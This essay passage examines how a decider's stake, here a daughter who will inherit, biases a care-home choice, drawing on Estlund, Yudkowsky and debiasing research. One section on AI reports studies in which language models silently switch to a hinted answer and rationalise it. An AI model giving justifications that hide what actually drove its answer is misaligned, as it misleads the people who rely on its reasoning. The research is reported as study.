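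In a debate with Estlund, the economist Bryan Caplan suggested a larger role for economists in political decisions. Estlund replied in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) that some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, and that this is enough to make it wrong to expect them to accept economists' authority. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if it is true, is a much better reason than the majority's "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's appeal to what people can generally accept was close to a circular defence of democracy. Estlund clarified in *On Bosses* (2006) that he thinks some people do have a right to be in charge, but not because they know best.

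Caplan has a point about the value of knowledge, but much depends on his "if it is true". The daughter's brother can't tell whether it is true of her. Her stake gives a reasonable person grounds to doubt her, so on Estlund's view it weakens her claim to decide even if she does know best.

Another reason to separate knowledge from authority is that the options can depend on who is choosing. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen makes this point in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, although he criticises Estlund's own argument. People who choose imperfectly from good options can do better than experts who choose perfectly from bad ones. Suppose the brother will pay part of the fees and visit every week, but only if he has a say. A third home, near him, then becomes possible. He and his sister might argue and choose clumsily, but their father could end up somewhere better than either home she was considering.

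In *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Caplan reports the philosopher Jason Brennan's reply to Estlund. Brennan accepts that expertise doesn't give anyone a right to power, but argues that ignorance and irrationality can be reasons to deny people power. In the family's case, evidence that the inheritance has biased the daughter could be a reason to take the decision away from her, but it wouldn't give the decision to her brother, who would need a claim of his own.

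Her best answer to Estlund's question is that her father put her in charge. If he signed the papers while he was well, knowing that she would inherit, he accepted the conflict of interest, whereas Caperton never agreed to have Benjamin as his judge. Her father's consent is a much better reason for her to decide than her opinion of her own judgement. But he presumably gave her the power so that she would use it for him, and he may not have been thinking of a choice in which every pound she saves on his care could become hers.

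### When a selfish act seems unselfish

Estlund's argument would apply even to someone with perfect judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* is about people whose judgement errs in their own favour. He suggests that humans may have evolved to do things that usually benefit themselves while sincerely believing their reasons are unselfish. A revolutionary, for instance, believes he is morally better than the corrupt rulers he wants to replace. He takes power intending to help everyone, then becomes corrupt too, without having planned to.

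Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If someone's mind works this way, taking power will often seem right to them whether or not it is, so its seeming right is weak evidence that it is. Yudkowsky's remedy is a fixed rule against cheating to gain power for the good of the group, even when doing so would benefit the group. He chose this wording over "even when it seems as if it would", which sounds more sensible, because people would reply that in their case it doesn't just seem that way.

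Yudkowsky defends the rule by its consequences, even though it seems to forbid doing good. If people cause more harm by asking each time whether the end justifies the means than by following the rule, someone who cares about results should follow it. He adds that creatures with the opposite bias would need the opposite rule. If they overestimated how much benefiting themselves harmed others, they might refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

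The evolutionary story is speculation, and Yudkowsky presents it only as something that may have happened. His conclusion about rules doesn't depend on it. The conclusion requires only that choices that benefit people seem right to them more often than they should. The experiments in which people learned their side before seeing the evidence support that, but they don't show that having power makes people worse.

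### How much it should count that it seems right

Some invented numbers make the argument easier to assess. Suppose that, judging by other families, there is a 30% chance that the father will do better if his daughter keeps the decision than if she hands it over. When keeping it is better, it will seem better to her 90% of the time. When it isn't, it will still seem better to her 10% of the time if she is unbiased and 70% if she is biased.

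It does seem better to her. The chance that she is right is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *f*),

where *f* is how often keeping the decision seems better to someone like her when it isn't.

| Chance that she is biased | *f* | Chance that she is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.7 | 0.36 |

If she is certainly biased, its seeming right to her raises the chance that it is right only from 30% to 36%. If there is a 50% chance that she is biased, it rises to 49%. In that case, she should also raise her estimate of the chance that she is biased from 50% to 69%, because biased people have this impression more often than unbiased people.

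Whether she should act also depends on how much a mistake would harm her father. Suppose that wrongly keeping the decision harms him three times as much as rightly keeping it helps him. She should then keep it only if the chance that she is right is above 0.75, because at 0.75 she is three times as likely to help him as to harm him, which only offsets the greater harm. Her chance of being right is 0.79 if she is unbiased, but well below 0.75 if she is as likely as not to be biased.

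She passes only if the chance that she is biased is below about 5%, which is a demanding standard, but she estimates that chance herself. If she decides after reflection that it is 2%, the formula gives 0.77 and she keeps the decision. Most people think they are less biased than others, so a biased daughter is likely to choose a low number. Her bias would then distort the result of a calculation meant to correct for it, even if she did the arithmetic correctly.

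She can adjust the other numbers too. If she tells herself her father could always move again later, a mistake looks less serious and she needs less certainty. She may also start from a number above 0.3 because she feels her family is unusual.

Her judgement is safer to trust when it goes against her own interest. If it seemed to her that she should hand the decision over, there would be only a 7% chance that keeping it was better, given the same figures and a 50% chance that she is biased.

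### Why not just allow for the bias?

In the companion essay *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky considers the objection that fixed rules are unnecessary because someone who knows about her bias can allow for it in her calculation and then do whatever comes out best. He replies that the reasoning she uses to allow for the bias may also be corrupt. He adds that some kinds of action occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never thought of and so left out of her calculation. He also says that his own moral inhibitions have protected him from serious mistakes he had no idea he was making.

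Suppose there are 1,000 daughters, half of them biased, and each keeps the decision if that seems better to her. By the numbers above, 270 would be right to keep it and 280 would be wrong. If each right decision to keep control counts as a gain of 1, each wrong one as a loss of 3, and handing over as 0, the total would be −570, compared with 0 if all of them handed over.

If every daughter knew exactly whether she was biased, only the unbiased ones would keep the decision. Of these, 135 would be right and 35 wrong, for a total of +30. Case-by-case judgement therefore does slightly better than the rule if people know their own biases perfectly, and much worse if they don't know them at all. It does better than the rule only if fewer than one in 20 of the biased daughters fail to notice their bias.

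The result depends on the figures. The small average effects in most experiments suggest a rate of false impressions far below 70%. But if bias raised the rate only from 10% to 20%, a daughter with an even chance of being biased would still be only 72% likely to be right, just short of what she needs. The starting chance makes a bigger difference. Suppose the brother hasn't seen their father for ten years and the social worker has 80 other clients, so the chance that the father will do better if the daughter decides is 60% before she consults her own impressions. If it then seemed to her that he would do better, she would be 77% likely to be right, even at the 70% rate and with the same chance of bias, and she should keep the decision. The rule is good advice only where outsiders would expect handing over to work better.

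### Exceptions

A fixed rule that works well on average will still sometimes be wrong. If all 1,000 daughters hand the decision over, 300 fathers will be worse off for it, and in 270 of those cases the daughter would have been right to trust herself.

Yudkowsky proposes that people should never murder an innocent person who has helped them, even if it is right, because they are far more likely to have made a mistake. But he gives a real example that counts against this rule. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three others boarded a Norwegian ferry to sink it because it was carrying heavy water for the German nuclear programme. A watchman found them, but let them stay when they told him they were escaping the Gestapo. Haukelid thought about warning him but decided this might endanger the mission, so he thanked him and shook his hand. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky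 thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he still can't bring himself to condemn what Haukelid did.

Yudkowsky also considers a philosopher who asks whether it would be right to kill one person to save five, stipulating that nothing else could save them. A human could reply that she can never be that certain, because her mind is unreliable. Yudkowsky rejects this reply as a dodge, since people may really have to make such choices. He ends up unsure whether he can endorse any rule that holds in every possible situation.

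That leaves him with a very strong default rather than an absolute ban, which seems right but brings back the problem of who decides when a case is exceptional. Believing that an exception is for the best can't be enough to justify it, because the person deciding will believe that in most of the cases the rule is meant to stop. An exception should depend on something that people without the stake could also see. If the hospital is discharging the father tonight and nobody else in the family answers the phone, the daughter should choose a home for him. She doesn't need to trust her own motives to know that the decision is urgent and that she is the only one available.

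### Who reads the rule?

The person a rule restrains may also be the one who interprets it. Benjamin took the maxim to require him to withdraw only if he had a direct, personal and substantial financial interest in the case, and he correctly said that he had none. The daughter could tell herself that she isn't judging her own cause, because the money still belongs to her father. Or she could call the move a trial stay, so that it wouldn't count as a decision about where he will live.

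A precise rule leaves less room for this, as Roberts might point out, but it can draw the line in the wrong place. A rule excluding only judges with a direct financial interest would have been very clear, but it would have let Benjamin hear the case. The vaguer test worked better in his case because other judges applied it. If the daughter has to apply a rule to herself, it should refer to facts her brother can check, such as whether one option leaves more money in the estate, rather than to whether she is being fair.

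It also helps to settle the meaning of a rule early. Yudkowsky warns people not to wait until they are tempted before asking whether they are wiser than their principles. He reports that people who brought him clever reasons for revising their ethics always wanted them to be less strict. This is only his impression of people he has met, but the daughter could apply the same check to herself. If she has reinterpreted her rule three times and each version has left her freer to choose the cheaper home, she probably isn't just clarifying it.

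### Would an AI need such a rule?

Yudkowsky limits his argument to humans. He regards corruption by power as a biological adaptation that would not appear by itself in a well-designed AI. He would let an AI judge case by case if its estimates were well calibrated.

Studies of language models give some reason to doubt their calibration. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The models sometimes switched to the hinted answer and justified it without mentioning the hint. Software trained on a model's internal activity could predict these switches before the model wrote any reasoning, about as well as another model could after reading all the reasoning. Saloni Dash and colleagues (2025) reported human-like motivated reasoning in models assigned a persona.

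The first study gives the model a hint rather than a stake in the answer, so it shows rationalisation without anything much like a wish. The persona in the second study comes closer, but the model adopts it on instruction. Neither study tests whether having power changes how a model behaves, so Yudkowsky could be right about corruption even if AI reasoning is biased. But a bias towards one answer can make a fixed rule worthwhile even if power doesn't corrupt the model. In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky himself wants an unfinished AI to shut down automatically if it ever decides that deceiving its programmers is right, because that decision would probably mean its goals had gone wrong.

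## What protects a decision against the decider's own bias?

Even if the daughter can't settle the doubt about her judgement by Friday, she can reduce the inheritance's influence on the decision. Some remedies work only if she notices that she is biased, while others give her a procedure to follow whether or not she notices. The most drastic take the decision away from her. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2025) make a related distinction for companies between debiasing, which changes how people think, and choice architecture, which changes how a choice is presented to them.

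### Warnings and training

The easiest remedy is to tell people about a bias and rely on them to correct it. Babcock and colleagues tried this with the motorcycle lawsuit. The warning changed neither the size of the bias nor how often the two sides settled. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Longer explanations can fail too. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, a detailed four-and-a-half-minute video did not reduce people's tendency to trust simplified accounts of science too readily.

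Showing people their own bias may help more. *Drawing Participants Attention to Their Own Biases Reduces Formation of False Memories* describes an experiment with 1,026 Democrats and Republicans, some of whom went through a demonstration of their own bias before seeing true and false political news. Those who did reported fewer false memories than the control group, especially of stories that suited their party. But it is hard to demonstrate the daughter's bias to her this way, because nobody knows what she would have chosen without it.

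Training that includes practice and feedback can reduce bias. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had 243 people either watch a 30-minute video about three biases, including confirmation bias, or play a detective game for about an hour. After each level, the players learned how biased their judgements had been. Their overall bias scores fell by 46% straight after the game and were still 35% lower two months later. For the video, the reductions were 19% and 20%. The effect on confirmation bias faded more. The game reduced it by 1.09 standard deviations at first but by only 0.58 after two months, when the video's effect was down to 0.26.

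The game also reduced forms of confirmation bias that it hadn't taught, so players had learned more than how to answer the practice questions. Straight after training, the video watchers were better than the players at recognising biases in examples, but the players were less biased. The daughter may likewise be able to explain confirmation bias and still check the entrance hall. The study's main weakness is that everyone received some training, so it can't show how much people would have improved just by taking similar tests again.

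People might also avoid a bias only while they know they are being tested for it. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They gave 290 business students a case about whether to enter a car race in cold weather, without telling them it was connected to the debiasing game. Students who compared two graphs could see that the engine would almost certainly fail. Of the students who hadn't yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of those who had. This is a reduction of 19% according to the journal's abstract page, but the figure is 29% in the printed paper. The effect had not faded significantly in students who had played about six or seven weeks earlier.

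The students picked their own training sessions, so those who trained early might already have been better decision-makers. They scored slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. But the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for these scores, and it was at least as large among students who trained within three days before or after the case. A bigger limitation is that most of the trained students still made the wrong choice.

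Reviews of the wider research are less encouraging. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. The average benefit was 0.26 standard deviations, enough to put a typical trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. Every trial had weaknesses or gaps in its reporting that could have distorted its result, and it is unclear how far the benefit extends beyond the classroom. The reviewers write in *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* that confirmation bias was "almost impossible to budge". In *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025), a workshop for software designers significantly reduced every bias measured except confirmation bias. Professionals in that study were more biased than students, and attachment to an existing design seemed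 to be an important factor.

Other recent results are more encouraging. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues gave more than half of one European country's national risk analysts 40 minutes of training (*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, 2025). Their confirmation bias fell, but they still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions. The researchers tested them straight afterwards and had no untrained group for comparison. Bishop and colleagues report much larger effects from a semester-long course (*Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, 2026). The course reduced four biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the reductions lasted up to 16 months. If other researchers can replicate this, the amount of practice may matter more than earlier studies suggested.

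None of this shows much about whether training reduces bias caused by wishes. The business students had nothing to gain from entering the race, and in most training exercises people have no stake in the answer, like the daughter whose father has nothing to leave. Training could teach a daughter who will inherit to look for signs of a bad home, such as an empty corridor at night, but it may not make her look as hard for them in the home she wants to choose.

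### Considering the opposite

People don't have to notice their own bias to follow a procedure meant to reduce it. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) reused the mixed evidence on capital punishment that had divided students in a 1979 study. They told some participants to weigh it fairly and impartially, which didn't help. They told others to ask at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and the bias disappeared. A similar instruction worked in an experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The two experiments had only 150 participants in total.

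It is hard to follow an instruction to be fair, because the person has to find out where she is being unfair and she probably thinks she isn't. Imagining the opposite result is a more definite task, and it brings to mind objections she would otherwise have missed. If the daughter reads a glowing review of the cheaper home, for example, she could imagine that it praised the expensive one. If she would then have wondered who wrote it, she should ask the same about the actual review.

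The method can work when people have a stake in the outcome. When Babcock and colleagues had business students list the weaknesses of their own side of the lawsuit, 96% of pairs settled, compared with 65% of pairs who did not make a list. The result of the negotiation counted towards the students' grades.

Stark and Milyavsky tested the same instruction on 468 law students. It reduced bias in their predictions of what the judge would award, but not in their opinions of what settlement would be fair. Predictions may be easier to correct because they can turn out to be wrong. Another team couldn't reproduce the benefit with practising lawyers in real cases, and suggested that people resist the method more when they care more about the outcome. The daughter is also making a real decision, so the method may not help her.

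Asking for too many objections can also backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been predictable. Because they struggled to think of ten, they apparently concluded that there weren't many. The daughter would therefore do better to list two or three serious objections to the cheaper home than ten. She could still undermine the exercise by choosing objections she can easily answer, such as the dated curtains. Her brother could prevent this by writing the list himself.

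### Fixing the method before seeing the answer

Some procedures hide the information people would need to steer a decision towards the answer they want. In *Blind Analysis* (2015), Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter explain how physicists do this. A computer adds a secret number to the result, and the researchers see only the altered figure while they look for errors and decide which data to exclude. They then remove the number and accept the result. Otherwise, they might stop looking for mistakes as soon as the result matched their expectations.

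Medical trials suggest how much blinding can matter. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) collected 21 trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same outcomes, but only one set knew which patients had received the experimental treatment. The assessors who knew exaggerated the odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's effect, by 36% on average. The outcomes, such as whether a wound had healed well, were open to interpretation, and the daughter's judgement of whether a home would suit her father is even more so.

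The daughter can't judge the homes blind, because she has visited both and would recognise them from a description of the garden. But a friend could remove the names and prices from the inspection reports and staff rotas and give them to a nurse who has seen neither home. The nurse's verdict would be worth more than another visit by the daughter, though it would be incomplete because the reports don't cover everything that matters to this man.

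Deciders can also fix their criteria before they know which option those criteria favour. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to choose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other was well educated. Participants tended to decide that the job required whichever quality the man had. When they had to commit to the criteria before learning the candidates' sex, the discrimination disappeared.

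The daughter could do much the same without any single dishonest rating. Suppose she scores the homes out of ten:

| | Cheaper home | Expensive home |
|---|---|---|
| Night staff | 5 | 8 |
| Food | 8 | 7 |
| Company | 8 | 5 |
| Quiet | 5 | 8 |
| Total, all weighted equally | 26 | 28 |
| Total, food and company counted twice | 42 | 40 |

A woman choosing a care home for her father might score each home on several criteria, then weight the criteria by importance. If she sets the weights after scoring, she can choose ones that make her preferred home win and still be able to defend them. Her father's doctor or an old friend of his could set the weights instead, without seeing the scores. She would still do the scoring, which her bias could also affect, so this works best for criteria that anyone can check, such as the number of carers on duty at night.

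Scientists preregister their studies to stop themselves from changing the criteria later. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to declare in advance which outcome they would measure, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes, such as better existing treatments that left less room for improvement, could explain part of the fall. But we would also expect a fall if earlier researchers had often picked the outcome that looked best.

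A vague plan gives very little protection against bias. If the daughter writes that she will reject a home with "poor night cover", she can decide later that one carer and a receptionist are enough. A criterion such as "fewer than two carers awake at 2 a.m." is harder to reinterpret. A scored forecast works in a similar way, because it settles beforehand what will count as a mistake. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy scores by 6% to 11% in a four-year forecasting tournament. Those forecasters answered many questions and learned the results, whereas the daughter will make this choice once.

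### Having to explain oneself

People who expect to justify a decision might reason more carefully, or they might only prepare better excuses. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research and found that the result depends on the timing and the audience. People become more self-critical if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their decisions.

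People who have to justify a decision tend to move towards their audience's view if they know it. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for further reasons why they were right. Tetlock showed in 1983 that it matters when people learn they will have to justify themselves. His participants read the evidence in a murder case. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict avoided the usual mistake of giving too much weight to whatever they read first, but those who learned it only after reading the evidence did not.

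The daughter's brother is therefore a poor audience, because she knows that he prefers the expensive home and she made up her mind before he asked for her reasons. She would do better to explain herself to a nurse whose opinion she can't guess, and who asks how she compared the homes and not just which one she chose. It is too late to arrange this for her first visits, but she hasn't opened the inspectors' follow-up, and she could agree before reading it to go through it with the nurse.

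### Arguing with people who disagree

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think people reason badly alone because reasoning evolved for arguing with others. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they propose that people are biased and rather lazy when producing arguments for their own views, but much more demanding when judging other people's arguments. In a discussion, each person can therefore concentrate on one side and leave the others to find the flaws.

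One of their main pieces of evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards, showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel always has an even number on the back. Most people choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone solved a puzzle of this kind, compared with 75% of small groups.

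In a further supporting study, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016) asked participants to solve reasoning problems and explain their answers, then later showed them one of their own explanations as if it were someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong.

The daughter might then see through her reasoning about fuss and grand places if a cousin offered it. But groups do best on puzzles whose answer everyone recognises once somebody explains it, and nobody can demonstrate that her father will be happy. Discussion can also make people who already agree more extreme. If she talks it over only with her husband, who would also benefit from the inheritance, they may find twice as many reasons for the cheaper home and no additional reasons against it.

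In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute agree beforehand on a test that could show one of them to be wrong. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted and used this method. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had reported that everyday happiness stops rising once income reaches about $75,000 a year, but Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth re-examined the data together, with Barbara Mellers mediating. In 2023 they reported that happiness levels off only among roughly the least happy fifth of people. Together they found a pattern that each side had missed, though one success doesn't show how often the method works.

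The daughter and her brother could arrange for their father to spend a week in each home, and agree beforehand on what would count against the home each of them prefers. She might accept that he shouldn't live in the cheaper one if the traffic wakes him on most nights. They would need someone else to record how he slept. They might still settle on a compromise that suits both of them better than it suits him, so he should have a say if he is able.

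### Declaring the stake

The daughter could tell everyone that she will inherit. Disclosure wouldn't change her reasoning, so her listeners would have to correct for any bias in it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with jars of coins. Participants guessed how much money was in each jar after a brief look from a distance. An adviser who had seen the jars close up suggested an amount. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high.

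These advisers suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was secret, and about $24 when the guessers knew about it. The guessers trusted the advice less after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than guessers who didn't know about the incentive. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected people to discount what they said, or felt that a warning entitled them to do so.

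Later experiments show that the effect of disclosure depends on the circumstances. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after she disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow her advice, because refusing would imply that she was dishonest. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to avoid the conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict if they kept it tended to avoid it, and their advice improved.

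The daughter can't easily avoid inheriting, so she is closer to the advisers with the coins. Her brother should know about the inheritance, but her openness doesn't solve the problem. He still has to work out how far to discount what she says, and he should do it when she isn't in the room. If she tells him about the money and then argues twice as hard because he "knows where she stands", he would have been better off learning about it from the will.

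### Handing over the decision

Giving a decision to someone without a stake can protect it even if the original decider doesn't notice their own bias. But that bias can return if the original decider chooses the person. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid those auditors from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

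Many of the false reports were probably deliberate. The experiment also changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of its effect came from assigning the auditors. Still, it shows that an outside expert offers little protection when the person she is checking has hired her.

Choosing which adviser to mention can distort the result even if every adviser is honest. Suppose an adviser approves the cheaper home 80% of the time if it is as good as the expensive one, and 30% of the time if it is worse. If the brother thought the cheaper home was equally likely to be as good or worse, one approval should make him 73% sure that it is as good. But if the daughter asks three advisers, who judge independently, and mentions only one who approved, the same approval should make him only 60% sure. This is because at least one of the three would approve 99% of the time if the home were as good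 and 66% of the time if it were worse.

Without hiding anything, she might ask one adviser, find his objections unconvincing and seek a second opinion, which she wouldn't have done if he had approved. Choosing when to stop would have much the same effect as choosing whom to ask. She could also defeat a remedy by using it too late, consulting someone after she has paid the deposit or setting the criteria after she has seen the scores.

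Her brother could prevent all of this by choosing the adviser, the criteria and the date himself, but then he could use them to favour the home that eases his conscience. They could instead write down five suitable advisers and take turns crossing off names until one is left. If they agree before the first call to ask only that person, neither can go looking for an answer they like better.
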